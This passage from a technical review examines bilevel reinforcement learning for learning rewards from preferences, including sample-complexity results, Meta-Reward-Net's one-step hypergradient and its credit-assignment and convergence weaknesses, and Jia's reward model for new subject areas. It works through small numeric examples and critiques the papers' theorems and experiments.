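Halving $\varepsilon$ takes eight times as many samples at the older rate and four times as many at the newer one. The difference comes from noise in the penalty method. The method's squared bias is of order $1/\kappa^2$, so $\kappa^2$ must be about $1/\varepsilon$. Its variance with $n$ samples is of order $\kappa^2/n$, so each reward update needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, and there are about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ updates. The closed form has no $\kappa$, so $\varepsilon^{-1}$ samples per update are enough.

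Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) showed in November, in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, that a penalty method can also reach the better rate. They evaluate both policies on the same trajectories, weighted to correct for the policies' different probabilities, so most of the noise cancels. In the two-option example, about 37 shared choices give the same accuracy as ten million independent ones.

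The November paper also weakens the case for the PL condition. It constructs a smooth policy that gives every action a positive probability but has a suboptimal point with zero gradient. The paper avoids assuming PL by using a penalty strong enough to keep the best policy close to a reference policy, and it assumes that a fixed set of features can represent the values exactly. On a small problem built to meet these conditions, with one reward parameter and two actions, eight times as much data reduced the average squared gradient by a factor of 2.86, compared with the 2.83 predicted by the theory. This is much more direct evidence for the rate than the robot curves are.

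### What a stationary point can look like

All these theorems guarantee only a small gradient, which does not ensure that the learned reward is correct. In the first row of the two-option table, where $x=-2$, the reward ranks the options in the wrong order, and following the full hypergradient lowers $x$ further. This happens because the model predicts mixed pairs badly, and the objective improves if the policy stops producing them.

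If $x$ starts below about −1.87, small gradient steps keep lowering it. By $x=-8$ the policy picks the better option 0.03% of the time and the gradient is −0.003. This outcome would satisfy a theorem that guarantees a small gradient. The gradient that ignores the policy's response points in the right direction here, but it is also tiny, because the policy picks the better option so rarely that judges have almost nothing to compare.

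Gaur and colleagues note that a small gradient would imply a nearly optimal outer objective if that objective also satisfied a PL condition, which they do not assume. Even that would not be enough to recover the true reward in the example, since the objective is optimized at 0.8 and the true reward is 1.

### When several policies are optimal

Without an entropy bonus, every policy is optimal in the example when $x=0$, so the outer objective has no definite value until we specify which policy the learner will use. An optimistic rule picks the optimal policy that is best for the outer objective, and a pessimistic rule picks the one that is worst.

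In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) choose the optimal policy with the most entropy. They prove that this policy is unique under their assumptions, and that the entropy-regularised policy approaches it as the temperature falls to zero. Their algorithm lowers the temperature gradually and needs about $\varepsilon^{-10}$ samples, compared with $\varepsilon^{-3}$ at a fixed temperature, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about a thousand times as many samples. They still lower the temperature because keeping it fixed generally led to worse solutions of the original problem in their experiments.

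A unique policy can still change abruptly. In the example, the rule always picks the first option when $x$ is positive, never when $x$ is negative, and half the time when $x=0$. The response term is therefore zero except at the tie, where the policy jumps and has no gradient. A guarantee about the gradient does not establish whether the learner ends on the correct side of that jump.

Saxena and colleagues allow several optima but require the one their algorithm follows to be isolated from the others. Ordinary networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, violate this requirement. Multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the policy the same, so the optimal parameters form continuous families and the Hessian has no inverse. The policy may still change smoothly with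 the reward, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) define the outer objective by the policy that a particular training algorithm returns, on average over its randomness, so they don't have to choose among optima. To differentiate this average, they replace each reward during training with a random signal that has the same mean. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, a reward of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 0.625 and −2 otherwise. The reward parameters then affect training only through these known probabilities, so the learner can estimate the gradient without differentiating through the policy updates.

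The method needs about $\varepsilon^{-8}$ samples when both levels have the same target $\varepsilon$. It also handles safety constraints on the policy, which can make the set of optimal policies change abruptly even when the reward changes smoothly. However, the resulting reward suits one training algorithm with one starting point, and a different algorithm might learn a different policy from it.

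## Meta-Reward-Net

*Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) estimates how a policy will respond to a change in the reward by taking one training step and differentiating through it, which takes little compute. The method learns from preferences alone, and it keeps interacting with the environment to produce new clips for a judge to compare. It shows how to train a reward and a policy together, but it does not combine demonstrations and preferences offline.

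Meta-Reward-Net adapts an idea from Meta Pseudo Labels, an image-recognition method. In that method, one network labels images for a second network and adjusts its labels according to how well the second network then does on images with known labels. In Meta-Reward-Net, a reward model supplies the rewards that train a Q-function, and the learner adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting Q-function predicts the judge's answers. As far as Liu and colleagues knew, nobody had used two-level optimisation for preference learning before.

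### One round of training

The method uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a Q-function and a policy side by side and gives the policy an entropy bonus. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the reward model, as before, and $\omega$ those of the Q-function. SAC reduces the squared error

$$J_Q(\omega,\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\omega(s,a)-r_\theta(s,a)-\gamma\bar V(s')\big)^2\Big],$$

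where $\bar V(s')$ estimates the value of the next state using an older, slowly changing copy of the Q-function. To predict a judge's answer, Liu and colleagues put Q-values into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P_\omega(\tau^1\succ\tau^2)=\frac{e^{Q_\omega(s_0^1,a_0^1)}}{e^{Q_\omega(s_0^1,a_0^1)}+e^{Q_\omega(s_0^2,a_0^2)}}.$$

The Q-value of each clip's first state-action pair replaces the clip's total reward. The outer loss $L(\omega)$ is the average negative log-probability that this formula assigns to the judge's answers. One full round has five steps.

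1. The learner draws a batch of past transitions and computes their rewards with the current reward model. It copies the Q-function and takes one gradient step on the copy.
2. It uses this trial copy to predict the judge's answers and calculates the outer loss.
3. It differentiates the loss back through the trial step and adjusts the reward model.
4. It discards the copy, recomputes the batch's rewards, and updates the real Q-function and then the policy.
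5. It also fits the reward model directly to the judge's answers, using the clips' total rewards in the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Liu and colleagues call this the auxiliary or supervised loss.

The learner updates the real Q-function and policy all the time, but carries out the trial step only once every 1,000 to 10,000 steps.

The constraint here is weaker than policy optimality. For a given policy, the Q-function that minimises $J_Q$ describes the value of that policy, which may be far from optimal. The policy approaches optimality only through the updates in step 4. The outer loss also treats the labelled clips as fixed, so unlike PARL's objective, it does not reward the policy for producing easy comparisons.

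### Differentiating through the trial step

Let $x_i$ be the $i$th state-action pair in a batch of $n$, and $s_i'$ the state that followed it. With step size $\alpha$, the parameters of the trial copy are

$$\hat\omega=\omega-\frac{2\alpha}{n}\sum_i\big(Q_\omega(x_i)-r_\theta(x_i)-\gamma\bar V(s_i')\big)\,\nabla_\omega Q_\omega(x_i).$$

The learner treats $\omega$ and $\bar V$ as constants, so $\theta$ enters only through the rewards $r_\theta(x_i)$. Differentiating gives

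$$\frac{\partial\hat\omega}{\partial\theta}=\frac{2\alpha}{n}\sum_i\nabla_\omega Q_\omega(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x_i)^\top,$$

and the chain rule then gives the gradient of the outer loss:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\hat\omega)=\frac1n\sum_i h_i\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x_i),\qquad h_i=2\alpha\,\nabla L(\hat\omega)^\top\nabla_\omega Q_\omega(x_i).$$

Liu and colleagues write this for a single transition. If raising the Q-value of $x_i$ would improve the predictions, $h_i$ is negative and the update raises the reward of $x_i$. If raising the Q-value would make the predictions worse, the update lowers the reward.

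The formula needs no second derivatives of the Q-function because the error is linear in the reward. The exact hypergradient multiplies the same mixed derivative by the inverse Hessian of the inner loss. The trial step in effect replaces that inverse with the number $\alpha$.

Suppose the trial copy gives Q-values of 1.0 and 1.5 to the first pairs of two clips, but the judge prefers the clip with the lower value. The predicted probability of that preference is $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Suppose also that the Q-function and the reward model are both tables with one number per pair, the batch contains just these two pairs, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the reward model's step size is 1.

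| | First pair of preferred clip | First pair of rejected clip |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value in the trial copy | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Derivative of the loss with respect to the Q-value | −0.62 | 0.62 |
| Change in reward | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Q-value after the real update | 1.16 | 1.34 |

The real update starts from the same Q-function as the trial step, so the two differ only because of the new rewards. The Q-function still ranks the clips in the wrong order, but the probability of the judge's answer has risen to 45%.

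### Only the first step gets the credit

In the tabular case, this gradient is zero for the rewards of later steps in a clip, unless their state-action pairs also begin another clip. The outer loss depends only on the Q-values of the first state-action pair in each clip, and changing any other pair's reward changes only that pair's own Q-value during the trial step, so its $h_i$ is zero.

In the two-place world, suppose a judge prefers "go to B, stay at B" to "stay at A, stay at A". The trial step raises the reward for going and lowers the reward for staying at A, but it leaves the reward at B unchanged. Had the learner solved the inner problem exactly for a policy that goes to B and stays there, the difference between the two Q-values would have been

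$$Q(\text{A-go})-Q(\text{A-stay})=0.1\,\text{A-go}+0.9\,\text{B-stay}-\text{A-stay}.$$

Most of the credit would then go to staying at B. For each loss, the table shows the direction in which it moves the four rewards and the best plan for a reward that points in that direction.

| Update | A-stay | A-go | B-stay | B-return | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through one trial step | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Shuttle between A and B |
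| Through the exact Q-values | −1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | Go to B and stay there |
| From the supervised loss | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Go to B and stay there |

In this example, the trial-step update alone would teach the agent to value the trip. The supervised loss, which Liu and colleagues call auxiliary, is essential here because it gives credit to every step of the clip, which prevents this. They say that neither loss can be removed.

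In the equations that Saxena and colleagues use for their hypergradient, the function $W$ adds the gradient of the immediate reward to the discounted gradients of all later rewards. For A-go it equals (0, 1, 9, 0), in the usual order. The trial step keeps the 1 but loses the 9, which is the missing credit, because $\bar V$ stays fixed. More trial steps would help only if the learner also let $\bar V$ change, and the credit would then move back one time step per update.

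With a neural network, changing one Q-value also changes others. Each $h_i$ then depends on how closely the network's gradient at $x_i$ resembles its gradients at the clips' first pairs. Successive positions of a moving robot are often similar, so some credit may spread along a clip. But it spreads to pairs with similar gradients, which need not include the action that made the clip good.

### A Q-value is not a clip's return

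Liu and colleagues justify their prediction formula by saying that the Q-value equals the expected return of the clip. This is not generally true. A Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes the clip's first action and then follows its current policy, but the clip often records behavior under an older policy. The Q-value also includes rewards after the clip ends. With 50-step clips, the length *SURF* (2022) uses, and a discount factor of 0.99, about 60% of the discounted weight falls on those later rewards.

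Two clips that begin with the same state and action always get a prediction of 50%, even if they diverge afterwards. In the two-place world, "go to B, stay at B" and "go to B, return to A" both begin with A-go. Any change to that Q-value affects both clips equally, so the outer gradient is zero however often the judge prefers the first clip. The reward function can still learn from the judge's answer through the supervised loss, which compares the reward for staying at B with the reward for returning.

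A more serious problem occurs when a bad clip starts with a good action. Suppose the true reward is (0.5, 0, 1, 0) and the Q-function is exactly right for the optimal policy, so going to B has a Q-value of 9 and staying at A has 8.6. A clip from early in training shows the agent going to B and back to A twice, which earns nothing. A second clip shows it staying at A for four steps, which earns 2. A judge who compares totals prefers the second clip.

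A Bradley-Terry judge would give this answer with probability 88% using the true reward, but only 40% using the correct Q-function. The outer update therefore lowers the reward for going and raises the reward for staying at A, even though both the reward and the Q-function were correct. To predict the answer with a probability above 50%, the learner would need a reward under which staying at A has the higher Q-value, and the best plan under that reward would be never to leave.

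Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones within a trajectory. One possible fix is to predict preferences from the rewards recorded in the clip plus the value of its final state, similar to how *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* models human judges. In the example, both clips end at A, so the final values cancel and the prediction again favours the right clip.

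Q-values could be useful if judges look beyond the end of a clip, as some people in Knox and colleagues' experiments seemed to. When two clips start in the same state, the difference in their Q-values depends on how good their first actions are in the long run, whereas total reward over two steps can rank those actions in the wrong order. But the judge in Liu and colleagues' experiments compares the clips' true total rewards, as the supervised loss assumes, so those experiments do not test this possible advantage.

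### What the convergence theorems prove

According to Theorem 1 in the paper, the expected squared length of the outer gradient falls to the order of $1/\sqrt T$ at some point in a run of $T$ updates. The theorem sets the step size of the trial update to $c_1/T$ for some constant $c_1$, which makes the result nearly automatic.

The outer gradient is proportional to the trial step size. If the gradients of the outer loss, the Q-function and the reward model all have length at most $G$, the formula for $h_i$ gives

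$$\|\nabla_\theta L(\hat\omega)\|\le 2\alpha G^3=\frac{2c_1G^3}{T}.$$

The squared length is therefore of order $1/T^2$ at every update, much smaller than the theorem's bound of order $1/\sqrt T$. With $T=10{,}000$, $1/\sqrt T$ is 0.01 and $1/T^2$ is $10^{-8}$. This argument needs one extra, mild assumption, because Liu and colleagues bound the gradient of $J_Q$ instead of the gradient of the Q-function. The theorem would hold even if the reward model never changed, or if every update moved it in the wrong direction.

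A small outer gradient does not guarantee that the Q-function agrees with the judge. For the clips with Q-values of 1.0 and 1.5, if $c_1$ is 1 and the run has 10,000 updates, the squared length of the outer gradient is below $10^{-8}$, but the Q-function gives the judge's answer a probability of only 38%.

According to Theorem 2, the gradient of the inner loss tends to zero as the number of updates grows, but the small steps make this hard to achieve within the planned $T$ updates. For a single Q-value with a fixed reward and no future rewards, each update multiplies the error by $1-2c_1/T$, so about $e^{-2c_1}$ of the original error remains after $T$ updates. If $c_1 = 1$, that is about 14%, however large $T$ is. The error disappears only if training continues far beyond the $T$ updates used to set the step size.

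These results say little about whether the method works in practice, and the experiments used ordinary learning rates instead of this schedule.

### Experiments with few labels

Liu and colleagues tested Meta-Reward-Net on nine simulated tasks. Six came from Meta-world, in which a robot arm handles objects, and three came from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), in which simulated bodies learn to move. A script provided the preferences by always choosing the clip with the higher true return, so the preference labels contained no errors.

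| Task | Labels | Training steps between trial steps |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah | 100 | 5,000 |
| Quadruped | 700 | 3,000 |
| Button Press, Window Open | 100 | 5,000 |
| Door Open | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Sweep Into | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 5,000 |

A person labeling at the pace of the judges in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments could give 100 labels in about eight minutes and 10,000 in about 13 hours.

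The most important baseline is PEBBLE, a 2021 method that *SURF* describes as having two main parts. First, the agent explores on its own before asking for any preferences, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. Second, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards of all stored experience whenever the reward model changes, because training on outdated rewards can make the Q-function unstable. SURF builds on PEBBLE by labelling unjudged clips with the reward model's predictions and by altering the timing of clips to create more training examples.

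Liu and colleagues also built Meta-Reward-Net on PEBBLE. They compared it with an older preference method based on PPO and with ordinary SAC trained on the true reward, which served as an upper limit. All the preference methods used the same initial exploration and chose questions on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed.

Over ten runs per task, Meta-Reward-Net had much higher success rates than the other preference methods on the robot-arm tasks. It also earned clearly higher returns on the three movement tasks, where SURF did about as well as PEBBLE. The PPO method failed on most of the arm tasks. None of the preference methods matched SAC with the true reward.

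Liu and colleagues repeated the Walker and Door Open experiments with 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 labels, using five runs each. Meta-Reward-Net's advantage over PEBBLE and SURF shrank as the number of labels grew. This fits their claim that the method makes better use of scarce labels. It also means that the outer loss matters less once the supervised loss has enough data.

Meta-Reward-Net is PEBBLE with the trial step added, so comparing the two is more informative than comparing unrelated methods. There is still some doubt about what causes the improvement, because the trial step also gives the reward model extra training on the same labels. On Walker, a run of a million steps includes about 1,000 of these extra updates, and the main comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from their number and how much from the way they use the Q-function. Liu and colleagues also chose different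 intervals between trial steps for different tasks.

They attribute this to the method learning a more accurate Q-function. They measured the average squared difference between learned and true Q-values on ten trajectories. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Method | Error on Walker | Error on Door Open |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Reward-Net | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
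| PEBBLE | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| SURF | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.32 |
| SAC with true reward | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.01 |

Meta-Reward-Net has the lowest error among the preference methods on both tasks, but the differences are small. Its error is lower than PEBBLE's by about 1.4 standard errors on Walker and 1.6 on Door Open. Neither difference would be surprising if the two methods were equally accurate.

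The Q-function's squared error is also a doubtful guide to behaviour. Preferences from a judge who never errs carry no information about the scale of the reward, and doubling every value of the true Q-function would produce a large squared error but still rank all actions correctly. The training curves are therefore better evidence that the method works than the Q-function errors are for the explanation of why it works.

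### Later comparisons on robot tasks

Other researchers have since used Meta-Reward-Net as a baseline. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested it with and without pre-training on poor-quality data. In three DMControl comparisons, pre-training raised the average final return from 215 to 672, from 200 to 734 and from 728 to 749, though the last difference was not statistically significant.

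The maximum return in these tasks is 1,000, so Meta-Reward-Net alone left much room for improvement in two of the three cases. On Meta-world, pre-training raised the average success rate from 4% to 46%, from 48% to 56% and from 66% to 78%, but only the first gain was significant. Results varied widely between runs; the 48%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of ±38 percentage points. Using labels better evidently does not remove the need for other data when labels are scarce.

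Mistaken labels are another concern, and Liu and colleagues list dependence on feedback quality among their method's limitations. *RIME* (2024) proposes a method for noisy preferences and uses Meta-Reward-Net as one of its baselines. In Meta-Reward-Net, a wrong label affects the reward model twice, through the supervised loss and through the trial step. Both losses have the largest gradients on the labels they fit worst. If the Q-values of two clips differ by 3 in the right direction, one wrong label has about as much effect on them as 20 correct ones.

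Later two-level methods have mostly been compared with PEBBLE or each other. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* reports better training curves than PEBBLE's on Walker and Door Open, two of the tasks that Liu and colleagues used. Its method reached higher speeds and learned more steadily on Walker, and opened the door more consistently on Door Open.

Saxena and colleagues later beat that method on Walker and Cheetah, but they did not test Meta-Reward-Net. Like Liu and colleagues, they used initial exploration, an ensemble of three reward models and questions on which the ensemble disagrees. But they allowed 500 labels, whereas Meta-Reward-Net did best against its rivals on these tasks with 100. It is therefore unclear which of the two methods is better with very few labels.

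### A two-level reward model for new kinds of text

In *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, Jia (2024) applies a similar idea to language models, without citing Meta-Reward-Net. Jia also judges a reward model by what another model learns from it. The aim is a reward model that works in subject areas for which nobody has collected preferences.

Jia's inner problem is to fine-tune a language model on written answers $y$ to prompts $x$ from one subject area, weighting each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ so that answers with higher rewards have more influence. The outer loss measures whether the fine-tuned model gives preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. All subject areas share one reward model, which the learner adjusts by differentiating through the fine-tuning. For a new area, the developer freezes the reward model and uses it to fine-tune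 on example answers from that area, without any new preferences.

Meta-Reward-Net takes one trial step, while Jia takes between 50 and 200. The extra steps make the inner solution more realistic, but the gradient then includes second derivatives of the language model's log-probabilities at every step. Jia's problem is simpler in one respect, because the reward applies to a whole answer and the learner does not have to decide which step of a long trajectory deserves credit.

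Jia tested the method with an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks. One was to continue product reviews in a positive tone, with one of four product categories held out each time. The other was to answer questions from 18 Reddit forums, with three forums held out each time. The fine-tuned model ranked 86% of the held-out preferences correctly for reviews and 75% for questions.

For the Reddit questions, GPT-4 also compared the model's answers with the answers people had preferred. The table shows the win rates averaged over the six groups of forums.

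| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55% |
| Direct training on the outer loss, without the inner problem | 54% |
| DPO | 57% |
| PPO, with fine-tuning on the new area's answers | 60% |
| Jia's method | 67% |

The comparison with PPO is the most useful, since both methods learn a reward from preferences in other areas and then fine-tune on answers from a new area. The difference of about seven percentage points suggests that training a reward model for its effect on later fine-tuning can help it generalise. Direct training on the same outer loss did no better than supervised fine-tuning, so the benefit does not come from the loss alone. The win rates are less certain, because GPT-4 always saw the human answer before the model's answer.

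Jia's convergence theorem has a weakness like that of Theorem 1 in *Meta-Reward-Net*. Its bound on the squared outer gradient includes a term that shrinks as $1/\beta^2$, and Jia concludes that a larger $\beta$ helps the algorithm converge. But increasing $\beta$ makes the weights $e^{r/\beta}$ more nearly equal, so the reward has less effect on the fine-tuned model and the gradient shrinks regardless of how good the reward is. The bound also contains a noise term that further training does not reduce, and the proof assumes that the language model's loss is strongly convex in its parameters, which is generally not true of neural networks. In the experiments, larger values of $\beta$, up to 8, improved preference accuracy, which is better evidence for using them than the theorem.
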